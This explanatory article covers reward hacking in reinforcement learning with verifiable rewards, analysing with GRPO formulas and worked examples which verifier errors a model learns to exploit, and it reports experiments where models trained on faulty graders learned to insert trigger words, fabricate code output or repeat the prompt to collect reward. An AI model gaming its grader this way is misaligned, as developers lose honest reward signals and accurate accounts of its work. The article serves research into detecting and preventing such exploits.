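# Which grading errors a model learns to exploit in reinforcement learning

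## How a grading error turns into a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it tries and shifting it towards whatever scored well. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In one variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic grader, or verifier. The verifier may be a short program that compares an answer with an answer key, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or a second language model, usually called a judge.

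The model being trained is called the policy. Given a problem, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training changes those probabilities. Each answer the policy produces during training is called a rollout.

RLVR is cheap and needs no human raters. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that many researchers have also assumed its rewards are hard to game. But verifiers make mistakes, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier rewards, even when the verifier is wrong. Some of these mistakes lead the finished model to habitually earn reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, while others have almost no lasting effect on it.

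### Two verifiers and their mistakes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a standard reward for mathematics problems. The model must put its final answer in a box, and a rule checks the contents. Suppose the problem is to subtract 1/4 from 3/4, and the model writes out some working and ends with 1/2 in the box. The rule compares the boxed answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working.

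For programming contests, the verifier runs the model's code against a fixed set of test cases. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the verifier might run the function on ten lists and give a reward of 1 if all ten outputs are in order.

Verifiers that use an answer key and verifiers that run tests can both make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. If the policy answers 0.5 and the key has "1/2", a verifier that compares the two as strings gives no reward. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards. A sorting function that drops repeated numbers will pass every test if none of the test lists contains a repeat.

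A verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates can differ a good deal, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models them separately. Gupta and Joshi quote its measurements on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

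False positives create a gap between the training reward, which the verifier assigns, and the true reward, which a correct grader would have assigned. An exploit is a way of answering that earns training reward through false positives. Once a policy has learned an exploit, its training reward can rise while its true reward stays flat or falls.

### One step of GRPO

A single mistaken grade changes the policy through the training algorithm, which in many of the relevant experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one training step into four stages.

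The policy first samples a group of G answers to the same problem. The verifier then grades each of them. Next, the algorithm converts the grades into advantages, by subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer i, m is the mean of the group's G rewards, s is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Last comes the update to the model's parameters θ:

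$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The gradient term gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make answer $y_i$ to problem x more probable, and η scales the change. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The sum includes only answers that the policy has sampled.

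Subtracting the mean makes each grade relative to the group's average. GRPO uses that average as its estimate of how much reward to expect, while PPO, an older algorithm, needs a separate estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the rarer grade when most answers in the group get the same one.

| What the verifier rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
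|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct answers and one wrong one | 0.375 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One wrong answer, with no correct answer in the group | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight answers | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

In the second row, the false positive is reinforced as strongly as the two correct answers, because the algorithm uses only the grades. It also lowers the advantage of each correct answer from 1.73 to 1.29. The effect is worse in the third row, where the policy cannot yet solve the problem. The single false positive is reinforced more strongly than the correct answers were in the first row, and the seven answers correctly graded as wrong all become less probable.

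In a false negative, the verifier gives a correct answer a score of zero. That score is below the group mean unless the whole group scores zero, so the update makes the correct answer less probable.

The last row shows why a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the parameters. The same happens when all eight answers score 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups", and *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and samples other problems until the batch is full. Only the grades matter, so if the verifier accepts eight wrong answers, the group is also silent and gives the policy no signal to correct them.

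### Random and systematic errors

A single false positive reinforces a wrong answer, but a lasting effect depends on later false positives pushing the model in the same direction.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides verifier errors into random and systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the problem or anything else about the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer (often together with the problem), such as its format, a keyword, or its distance from the right number. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a systematic error in a maths checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more.

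Two verifiers might both accept 10% of the policy's wrong answers at the start of training. The first accepts wrong answers at random. The second accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, which initially appears in one wrong answer in ten.

Consider two verifiers that each initially accept 10% of wrong answers, one at random and the other whenever a wrong answer contains a particular word. Under the random verifier, every type of wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.1. An update reinforces some wrong answers that happen to be accepted, but different ones are accepted in the next group, so over many groups no type gains on any other. Under the second verifier, a wrong answer receives 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, so any group that includes both kinds pushes the policy towards using the word. If the policy learns to do so, the false-positive rate rises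 from 10% towards 100%, while the random verifier's rate stays at 10% throughout training. A policy can therefore learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, because random errors don't depend on what the answer contains.

The same point in symbols will be useful. Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate. Under random error, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the two have in common, and what remains is the gap between them:

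$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With both rates at 20%, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.6. The signal is 60% as large as it would be with error-free grading, but it still favours correct answers.

Policies can also learn to avoid a systematic error when it lowers their reward. Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add long decimal numbers, using a verifier that rejected any answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to use repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with an accurate verifier.

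### What random errors cost

Random errors mostly slow learning down. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, training moves towards correct answers whenever J is above zero, and a J of 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. Experiments broadly agree. When Egashira and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 50% of the grades on either wrong or correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B finished at 82.2% to 85.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with clean grades. In code generation, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found average results within 1 percentage point of the clean run at noise rates of up to 20%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

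The first limit on this finding is the training budget, because a slower run that stops on schedule ends with lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems for 1,410 steps and reached 20.8% accuracy with clean grades, 18.6% at a J of 0.7, and 14.6% or 16.0% at a J of 0.3, depending on which kind of error dominated. They do not claim to know whether longer runs would have closed the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that more rollouts per problem did not close the gap on grade-school maths, and that the returns to extra computation fell off sharply.

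The other limit comes from the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, a common addition to the algorithm that penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. When the training signal is weaker but the penalty stays the same, the policy settles closer to where it began. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that under a fixed penalty, random flips lead to strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. In their experiments, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that drop may be because they trained without clipping, a standard cap on how far one update can move the policy. Gupta and Joshi note that a short run with clipping recovered about 6 points.

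### The same error rate, a different model

A verifier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it. The two imaginary verifiers above had the same rate at the start, but only one gave the policy anything to learn. A verifier with a lower error rate can also train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted wrong sums within a certain distance of the correct value, on either side. They then halved the range so that it accepted errors on one side only. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but trained worse models, probably because its errors all pushed the models in the same direction, towards guessing too high or too low.

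Watching the training run may not help much in detecting grading errors, because the reward curve rises in the same way whether the policy is solving more problems or collecting more false positives. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the errors that the verifier accepts. The developer also needs an independent check of correctness, or a way to tell in advance which errors are dangerous. Two verifiers with the same error rate can train very different models, so something other than the error rate must help decide which errors a policy learns.

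## Three conditions an exploit must meet, with a worked calculation

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that the harm from a verifier error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. When a policy could learn to trigger false positives, true reward either plateaued below the level it would have reached with a correct verifier or collapsed, often to near zero. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic errors tied to particular problems, which the policy had no general way to trigger, eroded accuracy gradually or had a bounded effect.

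The survey compares only the direction of effects, because the studies differ too much in models, budgets and reference standards to compare effect sizes. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and few of the trained policies exceed 32 billion parameters. The conclusion is therefore well supported for mid-sized Qwen models doing mathematics, but much less so for other models and tasks.

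Whether a policy finds and reproduces an exploit depends on several conditions, including discoverability, coverage, and drawbacks. Discoverability is how likely the policy is to sample the exploit during training, given what it already tends to produce. Coverage is the share of training problems on which the verifier rewards the exploit. Drawbacks are what the policy must supply or give up to use the exploit, such as skill, length, or the reward an honest attempt would have earned.

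A small imaginary training run shows why each condition matters. It makes one pass through 10,000 problems, with 64 problems per step and 8 sampled answers per problem, for a total of about 156 steps and 80,000 answers. The figures in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative, not measured.

### Discoverability

If the policy produces an exploit with probability p each time it answers, the chance that the exploit appears at least once in a group of G answers is

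$$1 - (1 - p)^G$$

With eight answers per group, an exploit that the policy produces once in 10 answers appears in 57% of groups, and one that it produces once in 1,000 answers appears in 0.8%. The other groups do not reinforce the exploit, even if the verifier would have readily accepted it.

Over a full run of 80,000 answers, the one-in-1,000 exploit appears about 80 times, in roughly two in five steps. An exploit with a starting probability of one in a million has only an 8% chance of appearing at all. For an even chance of appearing at least once, an exploit needs a starting probability of about 1 in 115,000. These figures are for a p that stays fixed until the exploit first appears, although training can raise or lower it for unrelated reasons.

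In the model of Rad and colleagues, a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the algorithm can only reweight what the policy already produces. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the number of rollouts limits which behaviours can be reinforced. Some experimental evidence suggests that starting frequency matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the product of starting frequency and a second factor tracked the loss of accuracy.

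Once the policy has sampled an exploit, the strength of the reinforcement depends on the other answers in the group. If the verifier rewards k of the G answers, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is the square root of (k/G)(1 − k/G). Putting both into the formula for the advantage, and ignoring the tiny ε, gives each rewarded answer an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{G - k}{k}}$$

The table applies this to an exploit that appears once in a group of eight, alongside different numbers of correct answers.

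| Correct answers among the other seven | Rewarded answers (k) | Advantage of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 |

A lone exploit on a problem that the policy can't solve gets seven times the reinforcement of an exploit that appears alongside six correct answers. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives advantages of 0.875 and 0.125 in the same two cases. The ratio is still seven, so the division doesn't cause it.

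Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly when honest success is rare. A training set full of problems the policy can't solve is risky because the few rewards it yields may all be false positives. Gupta and Joshi also list the supply of legitimate reward among the factors that determine how training responds to a verifier's errors.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a more general result about many updates. Suppose that a model's probability of giving an answer the verifier accepts on a given problem starts between 0 and 1. Under GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, if this probability settles, it settles higher than it began. The proof works for any reward with two values and doesn't require the accepted answers to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude from this that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts,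 including false positives.

Mroueh also trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths, with correct answers as the reward. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among the individual problems Mroueh tracked, those that started with a success rate of zero barely improved, as the theory predicts. However, the proof leaves out clipping and covers only the total probability of accepted answers, not how that total divides between correct answers and exploits.

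The model of Rad and colleagues gives a partial answer for a single problem. When several correct methods compete, the one that starts out most probable ends up with nearly all the probability. The algorithm treats an exploit that always passes as another correct method. If the policy uses a reliable honest method 30% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, the model predicts that the honest method will win, even though both always earn the full reward. The exploit can win only on problems where honest methods are rare or fail.

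### Coverage

A model of one problem at a time leaves out the interaction between problems. A real policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a reward on one problem can change its answers to the others. An exploit's spread therefore depends on how many problems it works on.

Suppose the policy writes a stock phrase instead of an answer once in every 1,000 attempts, and the verifier accepts the phrase on every problem. This is an input-independent exploit, because the same output works on any problem. In the hypothetical run, the phrase earns about 80 rewards before it becomes any more frequent, and all 80 reinforce the same behaviour.

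Now suppose the verifier has no such weakness, but the answer key has a wrong number for 500 of the 10,000 problems, a different one each time. These are instance-specific errors, because each rewards one wrong answer to one problem. If one answer in ten matches the wrong number, the policy collects 500 × 8 × 0.1 = 400 false positives. That is five times as many as it collected with the stock phrase, but they are spread over 500 different behaviours, at an average of 0.8 rewards each. Learning to answer 17 to one problem doesn't help the policy on another problem where the wrong number in the key is 42.

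At the start of training, the faulty answer key produces false positives in 0.5% of all answers and the stock phrase in only 0.1%, but the phrase is far more likely to become a habit. Each reward makes the phrase a little more probable on every problem, so the next reward comes sooner. A developer who ranked the two errors by their initial false positives alone would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

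The comparison assumes that the run makes a single pass through the problems and that the 500 mistakes have nothing in common. After ten passes, each private mistake would have been rewarded about 8 times, and the policy might memorise some of the wrong answers. The stock phrase would have been rewarded 800 times, even if it had never become more common. If the mistakes in the key were all of the same kind, such as a dropped minus sign, the policy could learn the single behaviour of leaving out minus signs, with a coverage of 5%.

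Is 5% enough? A rough answer comes from comparing what the exploit earns with what the policy's answers earn on average. Let c be the coverage of a constant answer, and suppose that the policy gives this answer equally often on every problem. The constant answer then earns c on average. If the policy's mean reward is m, the average advantage of the constant answer, before any division by the standard deviation, is

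$$c - m$$

A constant answer therefore becomes more common only if its coverage exceeds the policy's current mean reward. An answer with 30% coverage becomes more common when the mean reward is 20% and less common when it is 50%. If the verifier accepts the answer everywhere, it has the advantage until the mean reward reaches 100%. Rad and colleagues describe GRPO using the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which has the same logic, since a behaviour spreads or declines depending on whether it earns more or less than the average.

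Timing also matters because m, the average reward across honest attempts and exploits, changes during training. As the exploit spreads, m moves towards c but can't pass it, so the exploit's own success never stops its growth. Better honest attempts can reverse that growth. If their success rate rises from 20% to above 30% while the policy is still making plenty of them, an exploit with 30% coverage begins to shrink. If the exploit replaces most of them first, the policy has few honest attempts left to learn from.

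The rule is only approximate for standard GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the exploit works only on the 30% of problems that the policy never solves, and the policy solves the rest half the time. The policy's mean reward is 0.35, so the rule predicts that the exploit will decline. But in groups of eight, a rare exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 each time it works and about −0.93 on average each time it fails. Its average advantage is 0.3 × 2.65 − 0.7 × 0.93, or about +0.14, so the exploit becomes more common.

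A more serious exception arises when the policy can recognise the problems on which the exploit works. Suppose the verifier accepts any proof ending in "QED", 500 of the 10,000 problems ask for proofs, and the policy earns 60% overall. Writing only "QED" on every problem would lower the policy's reward, but doing so only on proofs leaves its reward on the other problems unchanged. The reward from the exploit should therefore be compared with the policy's mean reward on proofs, which may be close to zero.

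The smaller the set of problems that the policy has to recognise, the fewer chances it has to learn the exploit. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the "QED" exploit earns only about 4 rewards in the run, because only 4,000 of the answers are to proof problems. An instance-specific error is the extreme case, in which the set contains a single problem.

### Cost

An exploit can be expensive in five ways, which enter the calculation at different points.

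Some exploits take skill. Any model can return an empty answer, but to overwrite a test file, a model has to find the file and write working code to change it. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy too weak to produce a trigger cannot exploit it. Skill therefore affects discoverability, and with the same verifier, a stronger model may find an exploit that a weaker model never sampled.

A longer exploit is also less likely to be found. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, a ten-token exploit appears about once in 1,000 answers and a twenty-token exploit about once in a million. A long exploit may also push an answer past the length limit, and some developers penalise answers that the limit cuts off.

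An exploit's average reward is lower if the verifier accepts it inconsistently. If an exploit has 60% coverage and the verifier accepts it only half the time on the problems where it can work, its average reward is 30%, and that figure must exceed the policy's mean reward. Lower coverage would reduce the average in the same way, but the policy can't get around inconsistent acceptance by learning to recognise particular problems.

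An exploit that replaces the solution also gives up the reward that an honest attempt would have earned. On a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, switching to an exploit that always works gains only 0.1 in expected reward, while on a problem that it solves 10% of the time, the switch gains 0.9. An exploit that accompanies an honest attempt, such as a magic word at the end of a full solution, gives up nothing, so a policy could adopt it without any immediate fall in true reward. True reward would fall later if the policy stopped solving the problem because the word alone was enough to earn the reward.

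### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The fifth cost is departure from the starting model, which matters when developers add a KL penalty. The policy then does best by maximising its average reward minus b times its KL divergence from the starting model, where b sets the strength of the penalty. For a given problem, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

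Here π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rad and colleagues give the same formula for a single step of training, with the current policy in place of the starting model.

With b = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the verifier accepts only an exploit on some problem. If the exploit's starting probability is 1 in 1,000, its weight becomes about 22, against a total of about 1 for all other answers, so the best policy uses the exploit 95.7% of the time. If its starting probability is 1 in a million, its weight becomes 0.022, and the best policy uses it only 2.2% of the time.

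The difference is large because moving an answer from probability p to near certainty incurs a penalty of about b × ln(1/p). This penalty is 0.69 for the one-in-1,000 exploit, which is less than the reward of 1, but 1.38 for the one-in-a-million exploit, which is more than the reward. The best policy uses the exploit half the time when its starting probability is about 1 in 22,000. This threshold changes quickly with the strength of the penalty.

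| Penalty strength b | Final share, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final share, starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 0.01% |

An exploit grows much less if the policy can also solve the problem honestly. Suppose it does so half the time. With b = 0.1, the correct answers get the same multiplier of 22,000 as the exploit, so the one-in-1,000 exploit ends at 0.2% instead of 95.7%. The shares of the exploit and the correct answers both roughly double.

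These calculations use the raw reward, so they overstate how well GRPO's penalty restrains an exploit. In the formula Mroueh derives for GRPO, the exponent contains the standardised reward, which is the advantage from the previous round of training. The standard deviation of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is at most one half, so dividing by it at least doubles the gap between a rewarded answer and an unrewarded one. A penalty of 0.1 then restrains an exploit no better than a penalty of 0.05 would with raw rewards, and the one-in-a-million exploit ends with a probability above 99.7% instead of 2.2%.

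That result assumes the policy learns from exact averages over all possible answers. A real run learns from samples, and the imaginary run has only an 8% chance of producing the one-in-a-million exploit even once. For very rare exploits under GRPO, the limited number of rollouts may protect more than the penalty, but a longer run or a larger group weakens that protection.

### How far the theory goes

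The calculations above are rough guides because the theory of exploitable errors is incomplete. Rad and colleagues analyze random errors, but no equivalent analysis exists for algorithms like GRPO when the errors depend on the response. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field.

Moya and colleagues fill part of the gap for a simpler algorithm. They follow q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and work out when it grows. Write $s_E$, $s_C$ and $s_R$ for the directions in which to move the model's parameters to make exploits, correct answers and rejected answers more probable. The share q grows exactly when

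$$(s_E - s_C) \cdot (s_C - s_R) + q\,\lVert s_E - s_C \rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so for given directions, a larger share creates more pressure for exploits to grow. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when exploits differ from correct answers in the same way that correct answers differ from rejected ones. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones and exploits are shorter still, learning from correct answers shortens the policy's answers and so favours the exploits.

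In a simple simulated task, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were exploits at the start. At 10%, verifier reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model on a digit-replacement task designed to meet all three conditions. They first fine-tuned it on examples of which 30% were exploits. Every prompt contained a hint that would pass the verifier, and the model only had to copy it. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

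The condition has limited use for forecasting. It assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and it leaves out GRPO's comparison of answers within groups. It also applies only at one moment in training, since the directions change as the policy does. Calculating it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. For a suspected exploit, a developer can more easily estimate discoverability, by sampling answers from the starting model, and coverage, by running the exploit through the verifier on a range of problems.

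## Planted trigger words in arithmetic training

Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct controlled test of which errors a policy learns to exploit. They planted an error in a verifier that made no mistakes, trained a model with it, and then repeated this with a different error. They kept the correct verifier so they could track true reward throughout training.

### The task and the planted errors

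The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates unlimited problems with known answers. Each one is a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues adjusted the difficulty until both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with the correct verifier. The gap was large enough that a planted error could visibly reduce the improvement.

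Each training step used 64 problems with four sampled answers per problem. A run of 500 steps therefore produced 128,000 answers to 32,000 problems. No problem appeared twice, so the models could not memorise individual answers.

The main experiments planted two types of false positive. In the first, the verifier accepted every correct answer and also any answer that contained a chosen trigger word, such as "Certainly" or "python". This imitates language-model judges that a single word can fool. In the second, the verifier accepted near misses, which are answers with a relative error below a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 accepts anything within 10% of the correct value, and a threshold of 1 accepts almost anything between zero and twice the correct value.

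For comparison, other runs used random errors or systematic false negatives.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into plateaus, collapses and delays. In a delay, true reward is lower at first than in a run with the correct verifier, but it eventually reaches a similar level.

After training, each model answered each of 500 new sums 16 times. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of answers that are correct, and pass@16, the percentage of sums the model answered correctly at least once.

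| Verifier used in training | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Randomly rejects half of correct answers | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts near misses within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts near misses within 100% | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
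| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. For example, when the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, Qwen stopped using the mark and finished at 85.2%. However, when the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points behind the clean run, and the 500-step run was too short to show whether it would have caught up.

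"Certainly" and the near misses caused plateaus. With near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every answer earned a reward of 1, so nearly every group gave no learning signal. Under either threshold, the policy soon produced answers that the verifier nearly always accepted, which may explain why a threshold ten times as lax made so little difference to the final accuracy.

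Although its accuracy plateaued, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" verifier solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), almost the same as with the correct verifier. It could still do the arithmetic, but less consistently. Some of its improvement over the starting model may also have come from greater consistency, because the starting model already scored 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues sampled its answers with less randomness.

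OLMo fared worse with near misses. Its pass@16 fell below the starting model's, so it could no longer solve some sums that it had been able to solve within 16 attempts. Pass@16 fell much further in the "python" runs, where Qwen solved only 4% of the sums.

### Why the two words had different effects

Both words were guaranteed to earn the reward on every problem, so coverage can't explain the difference between them. The rest of the answer differed between the two cases.

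With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model opened with the word and then worked through the sum as it would have anyway, reaching the correct total of 79.637 in the example above. With "python" as the trigger, the model wrote that it would use Python, produced a short program, and made up the program's output because it had no way to run code. In the published example, the made-up total was −33.054.

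Unlike "Certainly", the trigger word "python" did harm because the policy learns from answers it samples, and in this model's answers "python" usually comes with code. GRPO and its variants reinforce the whole answer, so they reinforced the made-up output together with the word. In principle, a policy could write "python" once, solve the sum normally, and collect the reward without losing accuracy.

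The switch to code also puts honest attempts at a disadvantage. Suppose three of the four answers in a group contain "python" and the fourth is an honest attempt with an arithmetic slip. The three code answers each get an advantage of +0.58, while the honest attempt gets −1.73. If the honest attempt is correct, all four answers earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Such a group can therefore make honest attempts less likely, but not more likely. Once nearly every answer contains code, the advantages are zero in every group, and the training reward stays at its maximum while almost every total is wrong.

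### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues propose a number that captures this difference. The conditional advantage of a pattern is how much better or worse than average the answers containing it are, judged by the correct verifier:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $t$ is the pattern, $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain it, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have received from the correct verifier. The calculation involves grading a sample of answers with the correct verifier, converting the grades into advantages within each group, and averaging the advantages of the answers that contain the pattern.

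In a group of four answers with only one correct, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage in this group of +0.58, the average of the two, while one that appears only in two wrong answers has −0.58.

The value is positive when the pattern tends to accompany correct answers and negative when it tends to accompany failure. A policy that adopts a pattern with a positive value therefore loses little honest reward. The planted error doesn't affect the value, because the calculation uses only correct grades.

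### Sixty three-word triggers

Two words are too few to establish a rule, so Egashira and colleagues tested many more triggers on OLMo. They used trigrams, sequences of three tokens that here were mostly three ordinary words. Trigrams are more closely tied to a particular behaviour than single words are and gave a more consistent trend, so the pattern described below is probably weaker for single words.

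Each trigger needed its own training run, so the team narrowed the list. They sampled 10,240 answers from the starting model, 16 for each of 640 problems, and kept the 510 trigrams that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. Dropping those that contained punctuation or other non-alphabetic tokens left 149. The team trained a model on each of the 30 trigrams with a positive conditional advantage, and on a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. There were about 60 runs of up to 300 steps each. A four-hour time limit ended 18 of them early, in some cases because a collapsing model started writing very long answers.

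The outcome depended on both the conditional advantage and how common the trigram was at the start. Egashira and colleagues give one example of each combination.

| Trigger | Initial share of answers | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Correct working, with the phrase at each addition |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | The prompt, over and over, with no answer |
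| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Correct working that begins by adding the first two numbers |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct working without the phrase |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common or rarer. The rarer ones tend to appear in correct answers, so they became more common as the model got better at arithmetic, until the trigger alone was enough to earn the reward. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rarer ones faded away and did no harm.

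Egashira and colleagues attribute the last result to the lack of support from true reward. But by the break-even rule from the previous section, "let me verify" should have spread anyway. The faulty verifier rewarded every answer that contained the phrase, when the average answer earned only about 0.2, and about 15 of the 256 answers in the first step would have contained it.

Competition with correct answers may be the missing part of the explanation. In the single-problem model of Rad and colleagues, when two methods both earn the full reward, the more common one takes over. At the start, about 20% of answers were correct and 5.9% contained "let me verify". Both kinds earned the full reward, but correct answers were more common, and most of them didn't contain the phrase. This account is only rough, because "reason step by" also started below 20% and still took over.

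The comparison between those two phrases isn't a clean test of frequency either. Their conditional advantages are almost identical, and the harmful phrase, "reason step by", was about twice as common as the harmless one, but it also appears in the prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step. The model could produce the trigger just by copying the prompt, and it ended up doing only that.

Gupta and Joshi link the loss of accuracy to the product of a trigger's frequency and its conditional advantage, but the four examples don't fit this very well. Accuracy collapsed with "reason step by", whose product is about −0.017, but was unharmed with "let me verify", at about −0.008. It reached a plateau with "add the first" and "to the result", at about +0.011 and +0.033. It makes more sense to treat the two numbers separately, with frequency helping to determine whether a trigger spreads and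 conditional advantage helping to determine both whether it spreads and how much damage it does.

"Rare" also has a narrow meaning in this experiment. A trigger that appears in 5% of answers turns up in nearly one in five groups of four answers, and in about 13 of the 256 answers in each step. The experiment doesn't cover triggers that appear once in 1,000 answers or less often.

### A trigger that the model never wrote

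One of the additional experiments covers the extreme case. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so the error that had ruined two other models had no effect on it. The false-positive rate stayed at zero, and the training curve looked like the one from training with the correct verifier.

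The other planted errors harmed the instruction-tuned model more than the base models. With "Certainly", it plateaued much lower. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already write many correct answers without that opening, so the word had little connection with correctness. When the verifier accepted near misses, true reward fell at every threshold they tried except the strictest, 0.0001, where it plateaued. The model was probably already close to the right total on many sums, and a verifier that accepts close answers gives no extra reward for exact ones.

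A more skilled model can therefore be safer with one faulty verifier and less safe with another.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

In the main runs, the verifier rewarded every answer that contained a trigger word. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted wrong answers containing the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time.

With "python" at 80%, training was much slower than with the correct verifier but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell as before, then began to recover after about step 100 and reached a middling level by the end of the run. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

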